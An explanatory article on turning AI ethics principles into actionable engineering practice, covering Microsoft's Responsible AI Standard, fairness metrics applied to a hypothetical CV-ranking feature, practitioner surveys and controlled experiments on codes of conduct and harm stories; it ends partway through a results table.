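# Making AI ethics actionable for software engineers: the practices proposed and the evidence for them

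## What does it mean to make AI ethics actionable for a software engineer?

Responsible AI (RAI) is the work inside organisations of finding, reducing and accounting for the harms an AI system may cause, such as a loan model that rejects one ethnic group more often than another, or a chatbot that repeats a customer's private data. It usually starts from AI ethics principles, which are short, general statements that AI should respect values such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Companies and governments have published many of these since 2016. Engineers often report that they cannot tell from the principles what to do, so researchers, companies and public bodies have developed more concrete practices, including ethical requirements, automated tests, checklists, structured documentation, impact assessments, approval boards and written rules for AI coding agents. A practice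 may be easy for an engineer to use and still change nothing in the product, so the evidence for each practice needs as much attention as the practice itself.

### How a software team works

Nearly all of these practices attach to a step in a software team's ordinary routine. The team starts with requirements, which state what the software must do or how well it must do it ("the page loads within two seconds"), and keeps its outstanding work in a list called the backlog. Many teams take items from the backlog in sprints, fixed periods of a month or less. The term comes from Scrum, a common method for organising software work. According to the official handbook on Scrum Guides, the developers plan each sprint and are accountable for a "Definition of Done", a shared description of the quality an item must reach before it counts as finished. According to Age of Product's *Scrum Guide 2020*,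 under the 2020 edition a team may not release an item that falls short of that definition, or even present it at the review that closes the sprint.

While building an item, engineers also write tests, short programs that run the software on a known input and check the result. To add a change to the team's shared code, an engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to make that change. On GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, colleagues can discuss the change line by line while automated tests run on it, and the engineer merges it once the reviews are satisfactory and the required checks have passed, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A team can enforce these conditions. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that if a team requires one approving review and passing tests, GitHub disables the merge button until the change has both. A release then makes the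 merged changes available to users.

Practitioners are all the people who help build an AI product, including software engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 and found a rough division of labour. Product managers and requirements analysts often led the risk and impact assessments. Developers evaluated model outputs and compared performance across populations. Security and privacy staff worked mostly on encryption and access control. Familiarity with ethics principles varied more among people in the same role than between roles. An engineer may be implementing a requirement that someone else chose weeks earlier, and that person may or may not have thought much about its ethics.

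### The principles of 2016 to 2019

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) is the standard count of the early principles. Its search, which ran until April 2019, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

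Those figures show a near-consensus on vocabulary, but the guidelines agree less on what the words mean. Guideline writers who called for transparency variously wanted organisations to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or the money invested in AI. They often invoked responsibility but, as Jobin and colleagues observed, rarely defined it. Some held developers responsible, while others named designers, "institutions" or industry as a whole. An engineer who reads several of these documents could reasonably conclude either that she is responsible or that someone else is.

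Few of the AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed specifically addressed software engineers. Twenty-seven documents addressed several audiences, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 named no audience. Only three addressed developers or designers outside the issuing organisation. The principles reached more engineers than that number suggests, since some of the 24 were company rules that applied to the company's own engineers. Still, the low number fits the review's finding that the guidelines did not fully match principles to "actionable requirements". The sample leaned towards documents in English, and over a third of it came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

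### Five parts of an actionable rule

A rule is actionable when it specifies a named owner, a trigger, a task, a test of completion and a consequence if the task is not done. Software teams have such rules for ordinary bugs. The engineer who wrote the change is the owner, and opening a pull request is the trigger. Her task is to get a review and run the tests. It is complete when the reviewer approves and the tests pass, and she cannot merge the change until then.

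Even ethical guidance that looks concrete often lacks some of these. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 proposed measures from 13 frameworks and found that a common term such as "risk management" meant different actions, taken by different people, in different frameworks.

An imaginary company sells hiring software to employers. It plans a feature that reads the CVs for a vacancy, scores each against the job description and shows the recruiter the top tenth. Applicants will probably never see this feature. The scoring model has learned from records of whom employers hired, so it may also have learned their prejudices. A product manager writes the requirements, a data scientist trains the model, two engineers build it into the product and a designer lays out the recruiter's screen.

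Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states its fairness principle as "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Everyone on this team would agree with that, but the engineers could not tell from it whether they or the data scientist should check for fairness, whether the check belongs before training or before release, which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large, or what happens if they find one.

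Microsoft has gone a good deal further than the sentence on its website. In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for product teams. The structure, which Microsoft (2022) described in the announcement, runs downwards from each principle to goals, from each goal to requirements that teams must carry out, and from some requirements to tools that help. One fairness goal covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, housing and employment. The CV feature would fall under it, and the team's duties would run roughly as follows:

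1. Identify the demographic groups at risk, including groups that combine several characteristics (older women, say), and record them in the impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system may harm and how.
2. Check whether the data sets include those groups adequately, and collect more data where they do not.
3. Choose the metrics and the data for an evaluation, and set a maximum acceptable difference between the rates at which the groups get the opportunity.
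4. Run the evaluation. Then rework the data, the features or the training method to shrink the differences, with most attention to those above the maximum.
5. Document any justifiable factors behind the differences that remain, and publish both the differences and the factors for customers.

This improves considerably on the principle. The task and most of the timing are clear. The test of completion is only partly specified, because the team must set a limit but may choose its size and whether to express it as an absolute or a relative difference. That choice can decide whether the model passes. Suppose the team tries the model on 1,000 CVs from men and 1,000 from women, and it shortlists 120 men and 80 women. The model passes if the team allows a gap of up to five percentage points, since the gap between 12% and 8% is four, but it fails if the women's rate must be at least four fifths of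 the men's, since it is only two thirds.

The consequence of missing a target is the weakest part. This goal doesn't forbid releasing a system that misses its target; the team has to try to improve it, explain the remaining shortfall and tell customers. Microsoft's goal for human oversight is stricter, because a team that misses its release criteria must agree a plan with named reviewers for managing the gap. A similar duty applies to the fairness targets if a system later stops meeting them. The fairness requirements also don't specify an owner, although Microsoft removed internal references from the public version and may well name one internally. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company has since updated the Standard, which now covers AI agents, so version 2 is best read as an example of the method and not as current policy.

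A rule with all five parts might look like this for the CV feature. The details are invented.

| Part | In the bare principle | In a rule for the CV feature |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody | The team's data scientist |
| Trigger | None | Any pull request that changes the scoring model |
| Task | Treat all people fairly | Run the new model on the 2,000 test CVs and compare the shortlisting rates of men and women |
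| Test of completion | None | The lower rate is at least four fifths of the higher |
| Consequence | None | GitHub blocks the merge, and only the head of product may override the block, with written reasons |

The ratio in the fourth row is a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. With 120 men and 80 women on the shortlist, the ratio is 0.67, so the change does not go in. The rule is actionable because a team can follow it, but it may still be badly chosen. It leaves out age, ethnicity and disability, and a model could satisfy it while shortlisting unsuitable people of both sexes.

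### Grades of evidence

Suppose the company adopts a fairness checklist for the CV feature. Evidence that the checklist works could form a ladder with five rungs. First, teams adopt it. Second, they find it usable, meaning easy to fill in. Third, it helps them notice problems they would otherwise have missed, such as a gap between men and women. Fourth, they change the product by retraining the model or dropping the feature. Fifth, fewer applicants lose an interview for a bad reason. Effectiveness means that using a tool causes the change it was made for, which for most of these practices requires evidence from the fourth or fifth rung. Each rung is harder to study than the one before, and success on one does not guarantee success on the next, because a team can notice a gap and ship the feature anyway. Many proposals have yet to reach even the first rung. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI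 Risk Mitigations*, a public database, contains 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by who should act and at what stage, but its researchers caution that it does not show which measures organisations use or how effective they are.

### Where industry stands

The broadest account of actual practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026). It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025, with about two thirds from 2023 or later. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment. Such studies are good at showing what practitioners know, use and complain about, but they can seldom show that a practice caused a product to change.

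In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. Where fairness testing happened, it tended to follow a public scandal or the efforts of one determined employee. In one study it began with "water cooler conversations". Many participants had never heard of the open-source toolkits that compute fairness metrics.

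Since 2023, more practitioners have come to recognise ethical issues, including those with no formal responsibility for them. Companies have created dedicated roles, such as responsible AI engineers and AI ethics specialists. Some teams have standing procedures for fairness testing, and practitioners now adapt published toolkits and documentation templates to their own workflows. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the shift may come from who agreed to take part. In one study that avoids this problem, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad move towards treating AI ethics as important. On the evidence ladder, these changes are mainly gains in adoption. Deng and colleagues also found that more than 120 of the papers reported complaints of weak organisational support, and over 100 reported complaints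 that guidance and tools remain too abstract to apply.

The company with the CV feature might not have made the same progress. A few of the studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applies. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed largely improvised.

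The review has gaps that matter for anyone applying it today. Participants in the reviewed studies are mostly Western, and only nine papers include anyone from Asia. (Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the United States, about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another.) The studies focus on machine-learning engineers, RAI specialists and user researchers, with much less on the executives, lawyers and procurement staff who also shape a system. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field but also have some stake in it. Most of the papers concern older predictive systems, such as CV scorers. Few deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study the frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

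## Why do ethics principles so rarely guide engineering decisions?

Engineers seldom object to AI ethics principles. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 practitioners, and 91% said it was very important to design AI products ethically. Yet this agreement seems to have little effect on the products they build. Researchers have blamed the wording of the principles, the weakness of software engineering as a profession, a shortage of methods, the way engineers divide software into parts, and the belief that a written code could settle ethical questions. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so it matters which of them the evidence supports.

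### What engineers report

An early survey, *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020), covered 249 people in 211 software companies, most of them Finnish or American. About half of the companies developed AI. Many respondents were confused about responsibility, and 39% skipped a question about liability or answered "I don't know". Of those who answered a question about their own position, 49% felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused. But 36% thought a company had done enough if it met mandatory standards, and that users were then responsible for their own safety. About half believed that nobody could misuse their system, although a third of the companies had already had problems with software behaving unexpectedly.

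In a survey by Vakkuri and colleagues, companies that built AI answered much like companies that did not. The researchers took this to mean that the industry treats AI as just another feature where ethics is concerned, and they suspected that the published guidelines had made no notable difference. The suspicion is reasonable, but the survey could not confirm it because it did not compare companies that had adopted a guideline with those that had not. Most of the guidelines were also only a few years old.

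Engineers know privacy better than other ethics principles. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, companies most often claimed to follow privacy and security (41%) and least often autonomy and solidarity (7%). According to a summary by Baldwin and colleagues, Pant and colleagues studied 100 AI developers and found that they knew privacy well but had a limited understanding of fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.

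Law is a likely reason that privacy often comes first, since companies must comply with data protection rules regardless of cost. Similarly, Baldwin and colleagues found that their respondents' familiarity with the principles correlated most strongly with familiarity with government initiatives, especially the EU's AI Act, though people who follow AI law may simply read more about AI ethics too. Privacy does not come first in every study. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* often worked on fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, and less often on transparency and accountability.

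Practitioners are also unsure whom to turn to. In the 2021 survey, fewer than two thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about the ethics of their work. Only 13% thought company executives should share responsibility for ethical design. The respondents came through social media and mailing lists, so they probably cared about the subject more than most engineers. Pant and colleagues found that unclear roles led developers to pass responsibility to users or senior managers.

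For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that companies still do too little to put ethical guidelines into daily practice.

### Vague words and clashing values

The most common complaint is that the principles are too vague. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued more specifically that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", a philosophers' term for ideas that reasonable people interpret differently because their political and moral views differ. Organisations that all endorse fairness may therefore discover that they disagree about what it means only when someone has to apply it.

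The CV-ranking feature shows how quickly that happens. Suppose again that the model shortlists 120 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women. Suppose also that 150 of the men and 100 of the women are qualified, and that everyone shortlisted is qualified. The model has then shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. A data scientist could call this fair because qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, a standard known as equal opportunity.

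A colleague could call the same result unfair, because women reach the shortlist at only two thirds of the men's rate, below the four-fifths ratio. If the team evens out the rates by shortlisting 100 of each, it picks every qualified woman but only two thirds of the qualified men. As long as the model shortlists only qualified people, it cannot give qualified men and women the same chance and also reach the four-fifths ratio. The records that define "qualified" may reflect past prejudice, which is a reason to distrust the standard of equal chances for qualified people. Microsoft's fairness principle is compatible with either choice. A team cannot rely on fairness toolkits to settle the matter either, because several interview studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that practitioners who wanted to use them often did not understand the difference between such metrics.

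Principles also conflict with one another. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Each received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work. Interviewees said reliability can conflict with privacy, because combining personal records into totals protects people but degrades the data. They also described a conflict between reliability and fairness, in which one team deliberately restricted the variation in its data to make a pattern easier to find.

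In many of these cases the team favoured one principle over the rest. Sanderson and colleagues contrasted this with a balanced trade-off, in which the people with a stake in a system weigh its value and risks together. Teams hardly treated some principles as requirements. They tended to see human and environmental wellbeing as a welcome by-product, such as the environmental benefit of better forecasts of grass yields, and set no verifiable target for it. These teams were public-sector researchers, and companies with launch dates would presumably be less willing to spend time on trade-offs.

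Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, since judges have applied phrases such as "reasonable care" for generations. Mittelstadt grants that open concepts can help, because people can adapt them to each case. Problems arise when nobody has the authority to decide what a concept means in a particular case, and his main argument is that AI development lacks the institutions to do this.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

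Many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The medical principles have influenced hospitals and medical research. Mittelstadt argued that they owe this influence to four features of medicine, and that AI development has none of them to a comparable degree.

Doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put their interests first. The engineers on the CV feature have no equivalent. The employer pays for the product, applicants are harmed by its mistakes, and the engineers' company owes its principal duty to its shareholders. When these interests conflict, ethics becomes a contest between them. Hospitals face financial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients' interests to it.

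Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847 and has since made it highly detailed. By comparison, the codes of the two large computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical.

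The third feature is a set of tested methods for turning principles into rules. Ethics committees review difficult cases, professional boards discipline members, and clinicians draw on precedents more often than on the principles themselves. Each step from a principle to a specific rule involves a choice that needs its own justification, so universal support for fairness does not imply support for a particular rule such as the four-fifths ratio. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

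Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise or face a malpractice claim, while the ACM and the IEEE can at most expel an engineer, who can still carry on working. To support this argument, Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis in which having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour by itself. An effect appeared only where organisations had built the code into their culture and enforced it. A controlled experiment with the ACM's code also found no effect on engineers' decisions.

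The comparison with medicine does not show how much each of the four differences matters, and only enforcement has this kind of evidence behind it. Mittelstadt also acknowledged that medical ethics has not prevented serious misconduct by doctors. Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2019, as companies have created specialist responsible AI roles and the EU has passed its AI Act. The Act places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, but it does not make software engineering a licensed profession. Mittelstadt's proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to examine businesses as well as individuals, since developers can do only what their employers allow.

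### From "what" to "how"

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) offers a more hopeful explanation, arguing that the AI ethics debate had concentrated on values and neglected how to put them into practice. It cites a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions.

To find existing tools, the researchers searched academic databases and Google until July 2019, checked more than 1,000 results and reviewed 425 sources. They placed the tools in a grid with five principles as rows and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release, as columns. The principles were doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which covers whether people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. The tools for avoiding harm, for example, included a program for the data collection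 stage that strips out personal data a system does not need, and a tutorial for the building stage on making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

The tools were unevenly spread. Developers had the most tools for explicability at the testing stage, where statistical methods could estimate how much each input had contributed to a result. Tools for doing good were almost entirely for the planning stages, and few tools of any kind covered deployment. The team behind the CV feature could have worked out which words raised an applicant's score, but it would have found much less help in judging how recruiters would use the ranking.

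Morley and colleagues also judged that the vast majority of the tools were not actionable, because they came with little guidance on how to use them. Even the open-source code often had thin documentation and took a high level of skill to use.

Practical resources have multiplied since that search. Yet studies from 2024 and 2025 still report complaints that the resources are too abstract to apply, which Deng and colleagues also found in more than 100 papers. A shortage of methods can no longer be the main problem. The methods may be the wrong ones, as Deng and colleagues suggest when they call for tools made for particular products and stages of development. Or engineers may lack the time and authority to use them.

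The 2021 survey by Morley and colleagues gives some support to both readings. Only 13% of respondents had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct (20% and 24%). This suggests unmet demand for practical help, but 28% is modest given that almost all respondents called ethical design very important. Respondents and interviewees also found it hard to justify the extra time and cost of ethical design when they could show no clear return.

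### One component among many

Software engineers build large systems out of self-contained parts called modules. An engineer needs to know how to use a module but not how it works inside, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Modular design has been standard practice since the 1970s because it lets many people work on a system that none of them fully understands. Widder and Nafus (2022) argued in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that modular design also shapes what engineers feel responsible for.

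The 27 AI engineers interviewed for one study came from companies, universities and open-source projects, and all but one were men. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always saw dealing with it as someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team. Their reasons depended on where they worked in the supply chain, the series of people and firms that a component passes through before it becomes a finished product.

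Engineers who made general-purpose tools thought that harm depended on what others built with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. Further along the supply chain, an engineer had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had built it. He also did not think biased translations were his job to fix, because the client who deployed the service would have the final responsibility. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was closest to the users and could see possible harms quite clearly, but he was still glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between him and them.

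Suppose the company with the CV feature builds its scoring model on another firm's language model, which was not designed to rank job applicants. The CV team cannot inspect that model's training data, and the employer sees only a ranked list. All three parties can truthfully say that someone else knows more about some part of the problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the warning that modularity can diffuse responsibility in this way. The problem has probably grown with generative AI, since so many products are now built on another company's model. Recent studies in the review by Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who use pre-trained models see less of the original data and have less control over it.

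The evidence for the modularity argument comes mostly from what engineers say about responsibility, which may differ from what they do. Widder and Nafus also acknowledge that profit plays a part. Still, Vakkuri's survey and the study by Pant and colleagues used different methods and participants and found the same habit of passing responsibility along.

The engineers' position is partly justified, because somebody who writes a general-purpose library cannot foresee every use of it. The translation engineer has a weaker case, because he chose his components and could have checked the output for bias. Widder and Nafus noticed that their interviewees often described such decisions in the passive voice, as if nobody had made them.

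To remedy this, Widder and Nafus favour "located accountability", an idea from the scholar Lucy Suchman. Under this approach, engineers answer for the working relationships they have and are not expected to anticipate every possible harm. The CV team might ask the supplier which groups it tested the model on, and tell employers which groups the team itself did not test. If a checklist requires one engineer to know about the whole chain, the engineer is likely to guess or leave answers blank.

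### Deliberation in place of a code

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*. They argue that no code of conduct, however carefully translated, can tell an engineer what to do, because it will usually be consistent with several incompatible actions. An engineer who gets no real direction from the code may pick whichever value suits her plan, lose interest, justify the decision afterwards or rely on gut feeling. They conclude that people have to weigh ethical questions for themselves and cannot delegate the task to a machine or a checklist.

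Their alternative is for development teams to deliberate as part of agile work, the family of methods, including Scrum, in which teams build software in short cycles and revise it often. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2021), in *Empowered and Embedded*, argue that agile methods suit this especially well. The team's discussion has limits, because other people have already made many of the important choices. Gogoll and colleagues illustrate the levels of decision with a robot that cares for the elderly. The same levels apply to the CV feature:

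| Level | Question about the care robot | Question about the CV feature | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Should robots care for the elderly? | Should software help to decide who gets an interview? | Society, partly through law |
| Business | Should we build one? | Should we sell such a product? | Management |
| Product concept | What should it be able to do? | Should it rank every applicant or only flag missing qualifications? | Project team |
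| Development | How do we build its features within these limits? | What data do we keep, and what does the recruiter see beside each score? | Development team |

The development team deliberates about the last row. In another example, a team has to keep birds off a property and considers spikes, a falcon, high-pitched noise or moving the birds elsewhere. The team should compare the ethics of these options, but it does not have to decide whether keeping the birds out is acceptable at all. An engineer who thinks management has overlooked a serious issue at a higher level has a duty to raise it.

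This approach addresses clashes between values, which a list of principles leaves unresolved. *Codes of ethics for software development*, a summary from bidt, the German research institute where several of these researchers work, presents this as the approach's main advantage. But the 2020 paper's argument is conceptual, and Gogoll and colleagues did not test whether teams that deliberate build different products. For the CV feature, the decision to rank applicants at all probably matters more than anything in the development row. Deliberation also takes time, which many practitioners say they lack, and a team can hold a thoughtful discussion without changing the software.

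Vakkuri and colleagues warn against both handing ethics to a high-level committee and leaving it to developers without any method. They suggest that teams add ethical concerns to the backlog, where they become ordinary work. Teams could decide what those items should contain through discussion. Checklists and other tools may also suit deliberation better than Gogoll and colleagues allow, since Morley and Floridi's group regarded the tools in their grid as prompts for discussion.

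### Are the principles useless?

Some critics go much further, including Luke Munn, who titled his 2022 article *The uselessness of AI ethics*. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) make a similar case in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*. They quote the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's observation that AI ethics has no mechanism for enforcing its own claims, and they cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who in their account sees ethical guidelines as little more than marketing.

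They also describe interviews by Vakkuri's group at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected firms in that field to take ethics more seriously than most. Developers there recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. When asked about accountability, one interviewee said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule".

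The strongest sceptical claim is that principles do harm. Mittelstadt pointed out that signing an unenforceable code costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation immediately. It also gives legislators a reason not to pursue new regulation. If that is right, a principle that has no effect inside the company is worse than none, because it may delay an effective law.

One reply is that critics judge principles only by whether they guide individual decisions, though principles have other uses. Gogoll and colleagues, who are themselves sceptical that codes of conduct provide such guidance, summarise earlier work which found that a code can also help define a profession and give it a standard for judging its members. Morley and colleagues regard the shared principles as a necessary foundation, because people from different disciplines need a common vocabulary to state what they expect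 of a system and to judge the result.

There is some evidence that principles affect awareness. Several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that the Australian government's AI principles had shaped how practitioners there thought about fairness, transparency and accountability. In other interviews, practitioners said they first realised AI ethics mattered when their employers introduced policies on it. These findings might reach the third rung of the evidence ladder, helping people to notice problems, but they do not show that anyone changed a product.

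Principles might also help an engineer refuse work. If a manager told the data scientist on the CV feature to drop the comparison of men and women, she could cite the company's published commitment to fairness. Half the respondents in the 2021 survey said they would leave their jobs over significant ethical concerns, and Mittelstadt took some hope from Google employees' protests against the company's projects.

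But refusal can be risky. People interviewed by Morley and colleagues said that engineers who act on their own sense of responsibility, without support from senior leaders or a whistleblowing policy, may face retaliation and burnout. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. The data scientist can cite a published principle, but it will protect her only if someone with power in the company will honour it.

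The criticism that principles hold back regulation is harder to settle. The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, but nobody can say whether it would have done so sooner without the guidelines.

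## What have controlled experiments on engineers found?

To find out whether a practice changes a product, researchers need a controlled experiment, in which they divide engineers or teams at random, have one group use the practice and compare the results. Without random assignment, a fairness checklist could look effective simply because the teams that volunteered to use it already cared about fairness. Such experiments are rare. The review by Deng and colleagues included only two, although it left out research on software ethics unrelated to AI.

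### Why so few studies test effectiveness

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how researchers evaluate tools such as checklists, fairness toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. They identified 145 tools in late 2022 and chose 27 of them, which 37 publications described or evaluated. Most evaluations were small usability studies in which researchers ran workshops, interviewed users or watched them think aloud as they tried a tool. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and the evidence in two of those came from a classroom and a series of pilot workshops. Four in 37 is only a rough guide to how often effectiveness is studied, because the tools were chosen for variety and companies may hold unpublished evaluations.

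The test settings often differed from ordinary work. In several studies, an engineer worked alone with a toolkit and a public data set, such as records from the 1994 US census. At the company with the CV feature, the data scientist would also need time to run the toolkit and a manager willing to act on the result.

The wrong tool can also score better in a usability study. Berman and colleagues point out that many of these tools are meant to disrupt how a team usually works, while evaluators tend to ask how smoothly a tool fits into that work. The CV team would probably prefer a one-click fairness score to a rule requiring them to discuss the ranking with rejected applicants, even though the rule might help the applicants more.

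The effectiveness of these practices is hard to measure. Suppose a company introduces a checklist, and its next hiring model shortlists men and women at more similar rates. The improvement may have come from better data or a new manager instead of the checklist. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure whether a development process is more responsible or a product less harmful. They struggle to get access to engineers at work, and tools and working methods can change during a study. A laboratory study avoids some of these problems by keeping conditions constant, but it can show only that a tool works under those conditions.

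Education researchers face similar problems, since pupils switch classes during a trial and governments change the curriculum. The US Department of Education nevertheless runs a "What Works Clearinghouse", as Berman and colleagues note, to judge the evidence for teaching methods against common standards, but responsible AI has no equivalent.

### A test of the ACM's code

The simplest remedy is to show engineers the principles when they are making a decision. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals all had at least five years' experience.

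Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 vignettes, short descriptions of an ethical problem with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Most came from questions that developers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer could either download data onto a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it with access to the full text. They told the rest that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

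The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The researchers also tracked how students used the web page with the full code, and excluding two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

This null result has two weaknesses. First, the control group was also told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement rather than with no statement at all. Second, participants hardly needed persuading that ethics mattered, since 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

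The second weakness is the small number of participants. The professionals formed groups of 56 and 49. By the usual convention, a study can reliably detect a difference if it would find it four times out of five while raising a false alarm only one time in twenty. If about half the control group chooses a given answer, the smallest such difference is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/56 + 1/49)) ≈ 0.27,

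or 27 percentage points. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which comes from the detection rate.) For the students, in groups of 34 and 29, the figure is about 35 points. If the code had persuaded 65% of professionals to make the better choice on a vignette instead of 50%, the study would have missed the effect about two times in three. The true limits are higher still, because the researchers rightly applied a stricter test to allow for the number of vignettes.

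In one vignette on intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% of those without it. That gap would be significant on its own, but one gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 22 comparisons, and only a larger study could settle the matter. The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is therefore too strong. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Of the experiments in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no effect.

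A more promising result came from a vignette that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. The vignette asked whether the developer would write software that evaded a test in a similar way. Afterwards, participants could say whether any vignette reminded them of a news story. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had agreed to write the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 had, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013).

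Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 were willing to write the software. Among those with the code, 43% were willing, compared with 38% of those without it. These are questionnaire answers, and a developer facing a real regulator might act differently, but they suggest that people can easily endorse a principle in general yet fail to notice when it applies to a specific task.

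McNamara and colleagues suggested that engineers might make better decisions if they saw how their choices resembled notorious cases. But the researchers had not randomly assigned which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who had followed it may already have cared more about ethics, and those who had just refused to write the software may have found the story easier to recall.

### Stories for engineers who see no problem

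Seven years later, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, did assign stories at random. They had first spent part of 2023 observing a technology organisation whose data scientists mostly ignored the templates, training and personal coaching its governance team offered. One said straight away that the project had no responsible AI concerns, and another team filled in the templates after the work was over to satisfy a client. The researchers concluded that the organisation had enough guidance but its engineers did not believe it applied to them.

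Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news reports about race and gender had made this worse. An engineer who works on equipment maintenance can read about a biased hiring tool and decide that her own work is harmless. They therefore used a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of surprising and severe harm that the participant's own system might cause. In one, a company's maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a particular lift and postpones its repairs. Its only user, a disabled employee, is trapped inside for hours.

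The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised the study as research on evaluating machine-learning models, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about responsible AI. Each participant described a project of their own and completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment, listing possible harms and remedies. Everyone did the first part without a story. For the second part, some received sticky stories and others ordinary stories of similar length that the language model had written from a single simple instruction.

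| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without a story | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
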